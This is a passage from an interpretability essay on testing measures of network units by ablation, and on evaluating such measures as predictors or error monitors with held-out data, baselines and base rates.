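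A test is more convincing if the researcher states the prediction before the intervention, leaving little to fit afterwards. Suppose an AMD indicates that two task units back each other up. The researcher would then predict that removing either one will do little harm and removing both will do a lot. Repeating the same zero ablations on the same animals would be circular, because the AMD was calculated from the accuracies those ablations produced. Mean ablation on new animals would be a real test, especially if the researcher also removed a pair of equally active units that are irrelevant according to the AMD. Such a prediction would meet the recent calls, noted by Barez and colleagues, for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

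Ablation can't distinguish between some explanations. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. Keeping only A, only B or both gives the same outputs, so three explanations fit equally well. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output on, which rules out the explanation that includes only B. Doing the same with B rules out the one that includes only A, leaving the explanation with both units. An AMD can't run these tests because its masks can only turn units off.

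### Prediction without explanation

A measure that doesn't explain the network can still be useful if it predicts an outcome, such as whether a model's answer may be wrong or which of two checkpoints will perform better. The requirements also differ. For example, a measure used to monitor one fixed network doesn't have to be invariant to rescaling of the units' weights, because those weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

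A measure used only for prediction still needs evidence that it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this pragmatic view but warns that a test of usefulness with no null comparison or estimate of uncertainty can mislead in the same way. A monitor should be tested on prompts that were not used to choose the measure, layer or threshold, and it should beat simple alternatives such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The evaluation should also account for how rare the problem is. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong, and a monitor flags 95% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, then in 10,000 answers it flags 95 wrong ones and 495 right ones, so only 16% of its warnings are correct.

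A measure used to choose between models should not only correlate with benchmark scores but also predict the scores of model families that the researchers left out when they selected the measure. If it is used to choose a checkpoint, the checkpoint with the best value should perform better on new tasks than the one with the lowest validation loss.

Fine-tuning or changing the model can shift the values, so the threshold needs retesting each time. The values could also become misleading if developers start to train or select models for high ones. In the four-vector example, dividing one unit's output by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 would raise the matrix-based entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit without changing the network's answers.
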